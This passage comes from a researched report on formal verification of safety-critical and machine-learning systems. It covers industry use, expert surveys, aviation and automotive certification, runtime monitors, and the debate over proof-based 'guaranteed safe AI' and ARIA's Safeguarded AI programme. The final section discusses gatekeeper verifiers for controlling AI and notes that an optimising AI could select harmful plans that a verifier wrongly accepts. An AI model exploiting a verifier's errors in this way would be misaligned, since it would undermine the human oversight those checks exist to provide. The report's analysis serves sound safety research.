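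Heitmeyer also argued that "in many cases, deciding not to use a formal method is rational." Learning and applying the method takes time that a team might spend better on simulation.

### Later accounts from industry

Miller, in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, reports that industry came to use formal methods widely in safety-critical and security-critical systems. He thinks people overlook these successes because they still associate formal methods with early prototypes. Miller worked at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, which had experimented with the methods throughout those twenty years, so his employer was already committed to them.

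In 2015 Chris Newcombe and colleagues described a similar experience at Amazon Web Services, where engineers wrote designs in TLA+, a specification language, and used a model checker to search them for errors. New users got useful results within two to three weeks. In the database service DynamoDB, the checker found a fault that could lose data and that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. The shortest sequence of events leading to the fault had 35 steps. Newcombe and colleagues introduced TLA+ to other engineers as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", which avoided the off-putting name that Miller complained about.

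Amazon's experience supports the emphasis on early benefits and error detection. It also suggests that ordinary engineers can learn a specification language if it helps them find faults they care about. However, Amazon's designs did not control a physical system. A car maker's engineers would also have to model tyres, brakes and sensors, and they may need more than two or three weeks to learn how.

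### Questions to ask of a method

Anyone considering a method should first find out how its running time and memory use grow with the size of the system. Suppose two tools each take ten seconds on a system with ten state variables. With 30 variables, a tool whose running time grows with the cube of the number of variables takes four and a half minutes, while one whose running time doubles with each added variable takes about four months. A benchmark at one size doesn't show this growth, so a buyer needs measurements at several sizes.

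The same applies to larger networks and longer time horizons. For longer horizons, the buyer also needs to know how wide the computed sets become, because a tool can finish quickly and still return sets too wide to prove anything.

Another question is how much of the work survives when the developer retrains the network. The methods differ greatly here:

| Existing evidence | What the developer must redo after retraining the controller |
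|---|---|
| Set propagation through the network and plant | The whole computation |
| Learned barrier certificate | The check of the certificate, and its training if the check fails |
| Contract proved in a theorem prover | Only the check that the network meets the contract |
| Simplex switch with a proven backup | Nothing |

If the developer retrains a perception network instead, someone has to measure its errors again. The old labelled images may be enough for this, as long as the retraining didn't use them.

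It also matters who can write and review the specification. In the early 1990s, university researchers wrote a formal specification of TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that came before ACAS X. An industry group tried to write an English specification at the same time but gave up because the system was too complicated. Clarke and Wing report that aviation experts could review the formal version without special training.

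Writing requirements formally can also reveal faults before anyone attempts a proof. At AT&T, five engineers formalised 145 requirements for telephone software and found that about 55% of the original requirements were logically inconsistent. The benefit is much smaller for a network that has to recognise pedestrians, because that requirement is hard to state precisely.

A proof should rest on assumptions that can be checked while the machine operates. A monitor can detect weak brakes, for example, but it is much harder to check that current camera images resemble those in the test set.

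A buyer should also ask whether the method finds faults that testing misses. The faults found at Bell Labs and Amazon had survived earlier checks, which is impressive, but a proof team that starts after testing can only add to what the testers found. A fair comparison would also count the faults that only testing finds, such as brakes weaker than those in the model.

Finally, the result should be useful in a safety argument. Engineers can use "The car never reaches the obstacle if its brakes deliver at least b" directly, along with measurements of the brakes. "The network's answer doesn't change when each pixel changes by up to 2 steps" needs much more support, including evidence that the original answer was right.

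### What 130 experts expect

For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol put 30 questions to prominent members of the field. The survey was organised for the 25th anniversary of FMICS, a conference on formal methods for industrial critical systems. They started with the conference's chairs and invited speakers, added other leading figures, and cut the resulting 230 names to 170. They received 130 replies, three from Turing Award winners.

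They asked whether formal methods could deliver various benefits. The answers to six of these questions were:

| Promised benefit | Definitely | Probably | Probably or definitely not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved system safety | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Better software quality | 81.5% | 16.9% | 0.8% |
| Easier certification | 61.5% | 35.4% | 2.3% |
| Easier long-term maintenance | 60.0% | 36.9% | 2.3% |
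| Cheaper software development | 19.2% | 40.8% | 35.4% |
| Reduced time to market | 19.2% | 37.7% | 36.1% |

The top rows are weak evidence, because people who have spent their careers on formal methods were likely to say that these methods improve safety. The bottom rows are more informative, because over a third of the same people doubted that formal methods save money or time. The near-unanimity about maintenance is also hard to reconcile with seL4, where a small change to the kernel required about a person-year of proof repair.

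The experts were divided on whether anyone can design a trustworthy system without formal methods. About 38% answered "definitely" or "probably", and 62% answered "probably not" or "definitely not". In fifteen comments, experts gave examples of trusted systems designed without formal methods, such as aeroplanes. Others argued that nobody should call a complex system trustworthy without objective justification.

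Some of this disagreement came from the wording. Garavel and colleagues point out that someone thinking of simple systems and someone thinking of complex ones could give opposite answers while holding the same opinion. The experts also disagreed on what counts as a formal method, with some including the type checking in an ordinary compiler and others accepting only full mathematical proof.

When the experts were asked to choose up to four urgent research priorities, 70.0% picked more efficient algorithms, 68.5% picked more usable tools and 65.4% picked better integration with software engineering. Only 31.5% picked more expressive and user-friendly notations, although Heitmeyer's list of improvements began with a language that developers find easy. People who already know the notations may underestimate how much those notations deter others.

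Two-thirds of the experts agreed that academic researchers put too little effort into usable, robust tools. In their comments, they usually explained that universities reward new results and that nobody pays academics to maintain software. This is a problem for a company that wants to rely on a verifier for the lifetime of an aircraft.

### What a broader group of users reports

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed practitioners and researchers online and received 216 responses. They asked how people had used formal methods, how they intended to use them, and how difficult they found a list of known obstacles. Respondents intended to use the methods more than they had in the past, but found them hard to use. Scalability, skills and education were among the main challenges.

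Gleirscher and Marmsoler interpret the increased intention to use formal methods as a sign that people find them useful, and the difficulty ratings as a sign that people find them hard to use. Both inferences follow a common model of technology adoption, but they are indirect. An engineer may plan to use a method because a customer demands it, and a researcher because it is their job. A list of obstacles also prompts respondents to think about difficulties.

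Their findings closely match those of a 1993 study by Austin and Parkin, who analysed 111 responses from a sample of 444. A smaller survey of 31 people at nine aerospace organisations also identified education and tools as major barriers, along with the industrial environment. This agreement makes the complaints about training and tools more believable than any one survey would.

Bias in who responds affects the favourable findings more than the findings about obstacles. Suppose 100 engineers try a method, 30 find it useful and keep using it, and 70 give up. If a survey reaches 24 of the users and 7 of those who gave up, 77% of its respondents will call the method useful, although only 30% of the engineers did. The survey can still describe the obstacles well, because people who keep using a method know its faults well.

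The published literature may have a similar bias. Gleirscher and Marmsoler list 33 earlier studies on the use of formal methods and estimate that the writers' attitude was favourable in 15, neutral in 17 and negative in only one. They say there is little evidence that formal methods are effective and easy to use, and that most of it is anecdotal.

### What robotics researchers verify

Published papers show which methods researchers choose for robots. The 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues covered papers from 2007 to 2018. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and searched more widely. It narrowed 20,764 search results to 428 papers by removing duplicates and filtering by title, abstract and keywords, then to 181 by closer reading.

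| Approach | Papers, out of 181 |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime verification | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Synthesis of plans | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | 15 |
| Formal specification only | 6 |

Thirty-one papers (17% of the total, up from 13% in the 2019 survey) combined several approaches, so they appear in more than one row. Model checking was the most common approach in both surveys.

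In 117 papers, the researchers modelled the robot as a set of states and transitions, and in only 12 did they use differential equations. Most of this work therefore concerns a robot's decisions, such as whether to answer the door, and leaves out its physical motion. Another 31 papers dealt with at least one learned component. The yearly number has been rising since 2018 but was still only six in 2024.

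The way Azaiez and colleagues searched may account for part of this pattern. Their search terms included "model checking", "theorem proving" and "runtime verification", but not "reachability", "barrier certificate" or "falsification". They also left out Springer's database because it lacked search features they needed, although Springer publishes the proceedings of several leading verification conferences. They could easily have undercounted work on control and physics.

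Counting papers measures what researchers find interesting and publishable. A method can appear in 130 papers without any company using it, and a company that finds faults by falsification may never publish anything.

### The problems a 2026 report leaves open

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a June 2024 workshop published two years later, identifies modelling open, changing environments as a central challenge. Learned components make this worse, because researchers can verify some networks in isolation but still struggle to turn those results into guarantees about the whole system.

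Some perception errors are also more dangerous than others. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign will probably stop unnecessarily, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph limit may drive into a junction without stopping. An overall accuracy figure counts these errors equally, so the participants want specifications that account for the consequences of each error. Their other example is a car that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road.

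They also found no settled way to combine different kinds of evidence. A developer might have a proof about the planner, test results for the camera and simulations of the whole vehicle, but nobody knows how to turn these into an overall level of confidence, or even how to be sure that all three concern the same property. One proposal is to connect the components with contracts, as in the highway and drug-dosing proofs, and let engineers verify each component by whatever method suits it.

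To help engineers choose a verification method, some participants scored systems from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including risk, complexity of perception and how quickly a human would need to take over. They suggest scoring methods in the same way and looking for a match. They acknowledge that the scores are subjective, and they haven't tested whether engineers who use them make better choices.

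The participants suggest first asking which questions formal methods are best suited to, and do not assume that these methods are always the answer. They think AI may sometimes belong only in the parts of a system that aren't safety-critical. They also warn that developers can restrict a machine so heavily that it is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

They expect shared benchmarks, standard terminology and templates for evidence within ten years, tools that work together in the following decade, and broad acceptance by regulators after more than 20 years. In 1996, Clarke and Wing had already asked for tools that work together.

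These views come mostly from academics. Of the 31 organisers and participants named in the workshop report, only one lists a company affiliation. The surveys are not independent of the workshop, since Farrell and Luckcuck helped organise it and worked on both literature surveys of robotics, and Gleirscher took part. The researchers' agreement about the obstacles is still useful evidence, because they gain little from exaggerating how hard their own methods are to use. It is weaker evidence of what would persuade a car maker to pay for a proof.

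## What certification authorities accept as proof

Authorities have accepted proofs in place of some tests of conventional aircraft software for over a decade, though the workshop's participants expected broad acceptance by regulators to take decades. The rules that allow these proofs have other requirements that are hard for neural networks to meet.

### Replacing tests with proofs

Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Aviation authorities recognise it as one acceptable way to meet their regulations. It defines five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

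At the higher assurance levels, developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, and trace every piece of code to a requirement. They then test the program against the requirements. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code these tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may do something the requirements don't include.

The previous version left little room for proofs. HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists objectives that specifically called for tests among the obstacles. A supplement to the new version, DO-333, lets formal analysis earn credit in several places:

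- **Reviews.** A proof can replace a human review of whether the requirements are consistent, or whether the code complies with them.
- **Tests against requirements.** A proof can replace these if it covers the compiled program. It can also cover the source code, but then the developer must show that compilation preserves the property.
- **Structural coverage.** Where proofs replace the tests, the developer must instead show that the proofs cover each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unexplained parts.

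Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still necessary, because a proof about code cannot show that the hardware runs it correctly. Jean Souyris and colleagues reported in 2009 that Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380.

DO-333 also requires that the notation have an exact mathematical meaning, that the developer justify every assumption, and that the method be sound. *Relation to safety standards*, a page by AbsInt, which sells analysis tools for this market, quotes the soundness requirement from the supplement. Many neural network verifiers ignore rounding, which would make it hard to justify their assumptions.

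A developer who relies on a tool's output without checking it must also qualify the tool by showing that it is dependable enough for the job. DO-330 provides the guidance for this. The requirements are strictest for code generators because they can introduce errors into the aircraft's software. They are lighter for verifiers, which can only fail to detect errors, but become stricter if a verifier's results let the developer skip other checks.

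NASA-funded researchers simulated this process for a model checker and for CodeHawk, which analyses programs by over-approximating their behaviour. In another NASA project, Rockwell Collins did the same for the model checker Kind 2. If a verifier outputs proofs, the developer may only need to qualify the much smaller program that checks them.

In *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (2014), Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system. They showed what evidence each method could supply for DO-178C, but did not attempt a complete certification.

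DO-178C covers only whether software meets its requirements. Engineers decide whether those requirements keep the aircraft safe in a separate, system-level process. A proof that an aircraft avoids collisions if it follows certain advice belongs in that process and earns no credit under DO-333.

### Why neural networks do not fit

The toy braking controller, max(0, 0.5v − 0.1d), shows the problem with coverage, because two tests exercise all its code. At 20 metres per second, one test at 50 metres from the obstacle turns the unit on and another at 250 metres turns it off.

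If training had produced a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same two tests would still exercise all the code, but the braking command at 50 metres would fall from 5 metres per second squared to 1. Coverage cannot detect this difference, because the learned behaviour is in the weights and the code is the same.

Traceability also fails for neural networks because, as Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices traceable to specific requirements. Khlaaf and Ryan similarly write of autonomous vehicles, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, that formal methods traditionally assume a system's functions follow from how people designed and implemented it, and that this no longer holds for machine learning.

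Cofer illustrates the resulting worry about unintended behaviour with a collision-avoidance network that Boeing built and Collins Aerospace analysed with the verifier Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Checking a property of the network's outputs can expose such behaviour, but only if somebody thinks to check that property.

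### New rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from 2024, covers systems that enhance human abilities (Level 1) and systems that work with people as a team (Level 2). Its central idea is learning assurance, which adds checks on the data and training to the usual checks on software.

An earlier EASA project on neural networks proposed a W-shaped development process. Conventional development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. In the W, developers train and verify the model, then implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

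The concept papers mostly set objectives without prescribing methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) states that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet objectives such as defining a network's operating conditions.

Binding rules will still take some time. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and that comments closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also extended its concept paper to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 ("advanced automation").

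The industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, through a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE set up in 2019. The committee started with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyzes why existing standards cannot be relied on for machine learning.

As Cofer outlined an early version, developers would have to show that a trained network behaves properly in these situations:

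- inputs that fall between the training examples (generalisation)
- small disturbances to the training examples (stability)
- inputs near the edge of the conditions the network is meant to handle (robustness).

In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the document in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

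Cofer thought some networks could be certified sooner. At level D, where a failure has only minor effects, developers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. Networks with a few numerical inputs with known ranges might qualify even for level A, if developers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour by proof, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing. He did not think complex networks, such as those that process images, could meet the objectives yet.

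### ForMuLA: a network that predicts wear

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial neural network in the ForMuLA project, completed in April 2023. The network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Its inputs are measurements over a window of time, called condition indicators, that change as the bearing wears. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground.

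Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe the mathematics. They turned the requirements into properties of these kinds:

- **Stability:** a small change in the inputs causes only a small change in the estimate. For example, 1% of sensor noise might be allowed to move an estimate of 400 hours by at most 10 hours.
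- **Monotonicity:** the estimate responds in the right direction to the trend of an indicator over the window. If vibration rises more steeply, for instance, the estimate should not go up.

These requirements should hold for every possible input, but proving that directly would have been too hard. Kirov and colleagues therefore replaced each global property with many local ones, each covering the inputs near one point in the test data. They wrote these as linear constraints, which existing network verifiers accept.

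The verifier first computed an over-approximation of the network's outputs. If this did not settle the question, Kirov and colleagues used falsification.

Kirov and colleagues conclude that the approach is applicable, but the proofs leave large gaps. If the input consists of 20 readings and each proof covers a tenth of every reading's range, one proof covers 10⁻²⁰ of all possible inputs, and a million proofs cover at most 10⁻¹⁴. Most of the uncovered inputs would never come from a real bearing, but the proofs don't show that every realistic input lies near a test point. They leave both evidence for generalizing from the test points and bounds on the resulting error to future work.

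According to EASA's summary, formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its main certification objectives. The project relied on statistical methods for data quality. The summary also says the tools need to be more scalable and more widely applicable. Since then, seven tools have solved every query about the related networks in VNN-COMP, so scale is probably no longer the main obstacle for networks of this size.

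ForMuLA was a research project and did not certify a product. Collins also had a commercial interest, since Cofer lists "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among its goals. EASA's participation still matters because it is the authority that would have to accept such evidence.

Collins later presented a way to cover the whole input space, in a session published by MathWorks. The method divides the space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region, using smaller regions where necessary. It only suits networks with few inputs, because the number of regions multiplies with each added input.

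### Certifying the monitor instead

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance first published in 2017, removes the need to certify a complex function to the highest level. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the level of assurance that the hazard requires, while the complex function can meet a lower one. Because the monitor is usually conventional software, DO-178C applies to it as usual, and proofs about it can count toward certification under DO-333.

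The monitor and backup can still require a great deal of evidence. For airliners, authorities expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If a neural planner proposes a fatal manoeuvre once every 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup can fail to prevent at most one in a million of these manoeuvres. By the formula for failure-free miles, demonstrating this through tests at 95% confidence would take about 3 million interventions without a failure. The fighter jets' ground-avoidance system had 1,670 in flight testing. A proof can reduce doubt about the monitor's logic, but its sensors still need testing.

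Collins paired Boeing's neural planner with a monitor that predicted the paths of both aircraft and chose between the neural plan and a backup plan. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network. In European space guidance, ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) similarly places learned models inside a "safety cage".

### Road vehicles and the safety case

Several standards for road vehicles divide up the problem by the cause of the danger:

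- **ISO 26262** covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that stops responding. It ranks hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it.
- **ISO 21448** covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse.
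- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their training data and their behaviour after release.
- **UL 4600** covers the safety case for an autonomous vehicle as a whole. It does not prescribe a technology or set a maximum crash rate.

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at levels C and D. It gives testing against requirements a stronger grade, "highly recommended", at every level.

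A safety case breaks the claim that a vehicle is safe enough into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For the car approaching an obstacle, part of it could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car stops in time if its brakes deliver at least b and its measurements are accurate | Proof |
| The brakes deliver at least b | Track tests in the wet and with a full load |
| The camera system detects obstacles and measures their distance accurately | Labelled images and road tests |
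| The company finds out when an assumption fails | Runtime monitors and incident reports |

The proof establishes the claim in the first row. If the camera system misses one obstacle in 100,000, the car will still hit some of the missed obstacles, and a stronger proof would not prevent those collisions.

The engineering firm Edge Case audited the safety case of Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas. The audit took three months, according to *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* in Today's Trucking. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of the evidence, and compared them with federal guidance and with standards including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. It called the case "well-structured" and "actively maintained".

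The article describes the evidence in a safety case as engineering analyses, simulations, closed-course tests and data from real operations. The public account doesn't say whether Aurora's analyses include formal proofs. The audit's independence is open to question because Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though the companies say he had no part in choosing the project or reviewing its findings.

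### Required, credited or allowed

| Area | Main document | Status of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional aircraft software | DO-178C with DO-333 | Credited in place of some reviews and tests |
| Neural networks in aircraft | EASA's concept papers; ARP6983 / ED-324 in draft | Allowed, with no settled rules for credit |
| Railway software | EN 50128 and its successor | Highly recommended by EN 50128 at the two strictest levels |
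| Conventional car software | ISO 26262 | Recommended at the two strictest levels |
| Autonomous road vehicles | UL 4600 | Allowed as evidence in a safety case |

None of these documents requires formal proof. EN 50128 comes closest, because a developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative. In computer security, however, the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products, does require a formally verified design.

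An aircraft developer who proves a piece of software correct can get credit for the proof, which means cancelling some of the tests and recovering part of the cost. A car maker is permitted to add a proof to its safety case, but no rule specifies which tests the proof replaces, so the company will probably pay for both.

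## The argument over extending these proofs to general-purpose AI

Every machine described so far has a limited job, such as stopping a car or setting a drug dose. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that can attempt almost any task. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only way to control such systems, because even a superhumanly intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They proposed proving simple sensors, memory and processors correct first, then building larger systems from them.

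Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combined this with several similar proposals. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. Their framework has three parts, each with a counterpart in the proof about the braking car:

| Part | For the car | For a general-purpose AI system |
|---|---|---|
| World model, which predicts the effects of the system's outputs | Equations of motion and a minimum braking rate | People, institutions, living cells and other software |
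| Safety specification, which defines acceptable effects | Never reach the obstacle | Never cause harm, for example |
| Verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | KeYmaera X | A theorem prover, or a program that bounds the probability of harm |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. The car's proof would get the top verifier grade, 10, because a person can read and check it. Falsification would get about 4, below the minimum of 8 they want for strong guarantees. The specification "never reach the obstacle" gets only 3 out of 7 because it covers one limited property. A grade of 7 would require specifying everything people might want in every situation.

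They grade hand-built world models, such as those for aircraft controllers, 4 or 5 out of 5. But a 4 requires a proof that the model follows from the laws of physics. The car's braking rate comes from track tests, so its model looks more like a 3, which means that experts have audited it. So even for a car, the proof is much stronger than the model and the specification.

### Where the correspondence breaks

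The car's model needs only a few quantities because nothing else affects whether the car hits the obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. For an assistant that answers questions, those effects depend on what people do with the answers. An explanation of how to disconnect a smoke alarm helps both a tenant who is replacing one and an arsonist.

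Biology is hard to model too. One of the framework's examples is an AI system that checks whether the risk from a DNA sequence is below a set limit. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately tiny set of genes. Predicting whether an unfamiliar virus would harm people would require far more. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that a proposal relying on such modelling would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal which molecules are toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

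Harm is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. People disagree about borderline cases, and whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. The specification could instead ban advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

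A nearly correct specification may not be enough if the AI system searches for plans that score well. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but the verifier wrongly accepts it. A system that considers ten million plans will find about ten of these, and it will pick one if it scores better than the safe plans. A low error rate on typical plans therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the chosen ones. Errors in the world model can cause the same problem.

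The proof also has to describe the machine actually in use. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proof certificates could help rival parties cooperate with little trust, and compare this to nuclear treaties whose parties can check each other's activities. However, inspectors do much of that checking. A buyer would likewise have to inspect a DNA synthesiser to confirm that its circuits match the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it.

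### The proponents' replies

**Uncertainty can be part of the guarantee.** Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proven safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a system that acts once a second and has an ε of one in a million, this gives 92% for a day but practically zero for a year. Keeping it at 99% for a year requires an ε of about one in 3 billion. By the formula for failure-free miles, confirming such a low rate by observation would take about 300 years of error-free operation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but the risk over a year falls only if the developer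 improves the model during that year.

Instead of predicting what a person will do, the model can allow any behaviour within some set, but the verifier must then prove safety for every behaviour in that set. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from the path of a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and might step out at 2 metres per second. The pedestrian could be in front of the car within half a second, so the car must always be able either to stop before reaching that point or to pass it within half a second. Ignoring the car's length, this is possible only at 5 metres per second or less, so the car would have to slow to that speed whenever it passed someone standing near the kerb.

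This cautious approach works for a car because even the worst pedestrian can move only a short distance in half a second. There is no similar limit on what a chatbot's users can do with an answer, so almost no useful answer will pass a check that allows for everything they could do.

Partial specifications are still useful. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain known pathogens. Verifying the synthesiser requires only a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that its software never produces a match, not a simulation of the human body. The synthesiser could still make a pathogen that isn't on the list. They also cite 2022 work by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, which recommends specifying the behaviour of the whole system when its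 parts are hard to specify, as researchers already do for vehicles with cameras.

**The verifier can check the output instead of the AI system.** If an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, a proof that the two programs behave identically is enough to show the translation is correct, however the AI produced it. This is the most convincing of the replies, because it avoids the limits on how large a network verifiers can handle. Runtime monitors already do something similar when they check a controller's commands. But checking outputs only works when somebody can define their acceptable effects, which is possible for code and braking commands but not for most advice.

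Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it accepts before anyone carries it out, while the AI system only needs to predict the results of one plan well enough to succeed and can correct mistakes as it goes. The AI system's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form nobody can audit.

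### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its first director. The programme began in mid-2024 with three parts: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning to use those tools, and applications. ARIA meant it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams joined the applications part.

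ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025 and moved its £18 million into the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, though the existing projects could finish.

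ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that second decision. The original plan was to offer a safer way of using AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that the most dangerous systems might not become openly available. ARIA says rapid progress has shown this hypothesis to be false. Nora Ammann then replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In the revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

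The programme now focuses on protecting software and hardware from attack. ARIA has awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA programme that secured the Little Bird helicopter, now runs ARIA.

The results for physical systems are still modest. In ARIA's featured example, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. The team is working with companies to build and test AI tools, but ARIA's description doesn't mention a deployed system with a proven guarantee.

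ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, before anyone had tested the original idea at scale, so the change isn't evidence that the idea was impossible. But it does mean the programme will probably provide little evidence about guarantees for general-purpose AI in the physical world before it ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to move into energy, transport and medical devices later. She also lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system in front of them, which is the difficulty with the DNA synthesiser.

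### Proving the parts around the model

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a narrower programme. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data, such as language models and models that combine vision with language. Developers increasingly use them in vehicles and robots. Zheng and colleagues don't try to prove the foundation model correct. They want engineers to concentrate on parts with precise requirements:

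- **Interfaces:** a perception system should report its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is reliable, and should be able to answer "unknown".
- **Contracts:** each component states what it assumes and what it promises, as in the highway proof.
- **Transformations:** converting one representation into another should preserve its meaning.
- **Generated code and specifications:** a separate tool checks whatever the foundation model writes.

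A delivery robot's language model might read "leave it by the back door" and propose a route. One checker can confirm that the route stays on permitted paths, another can verify that the software correctly converts it into motor commands, and a Simplex switch can stop the robot. None of this shows that the robot has found the back door. The safety argument also depends on the map being accurate. If the vision system labels a sleeping dog as a doormat, a route over the dog can pass every check.

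Zheng and colleagues cite working demonstrations of some elements:

| Element | Demonstration | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from traffic rules | TARGET uses a language model to put rules into a restricted language, then builds driving scenarios with ordinary algorithms | Simulated tests |
| Tests from accident reports | SAFE extracts the participants and causes of a crash, then recreates it | Simulated tests |
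| Specifications for conventional software | A foundation model proposes them, and a verifier checks them | Machine-checked specifications |
| Decision rules containing neural components | Neuro-symbolic behaviour trees, which arrange checks and actions in a tree | Proofs in temporal logic |
| A neural controller with its plant | Emergency braking, verified with star sets | Proof about a model |

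In the driving examples, the foundation models help produce tests, while the proof concerns a much smaller network trained to brake. Zheng and colleagues call verified planning with foundation models an open problem and don't report a vehicle that uses the whole design. Simplex switches have worked in aircraft, but not with the interfaces proposed here.

### Feasibility and the word "guarantee"

Some of the disagreement is about what people can build. A DNA screening system with a reliable bound on its errors would answer part of the biological objection, and a verified planner that used a foundation model would be progress in robotics. Using AI to write proofs more easily would not be enough for either. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-assisted development of verified software but says it can't replace other work on AI safety.

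The two sides also disagree about whether to call the result a "guarantee", which experiments can't settle. Critics tend to reserve the word for a promise about what will happen in the physical world, which no proof can provide by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for a proof about a model, a bound on the probability of harm, or even an estimate that approaches a valid bound as computing time increases. They point out that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. A critic would still call the new figure an estimate rather than a guarantee.

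Strict definitions can also make a guarantee impossible. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim and a trusted system as one that people assume is safe. They define artificial general intelligence as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability, and show that no system can meet all three definitions.

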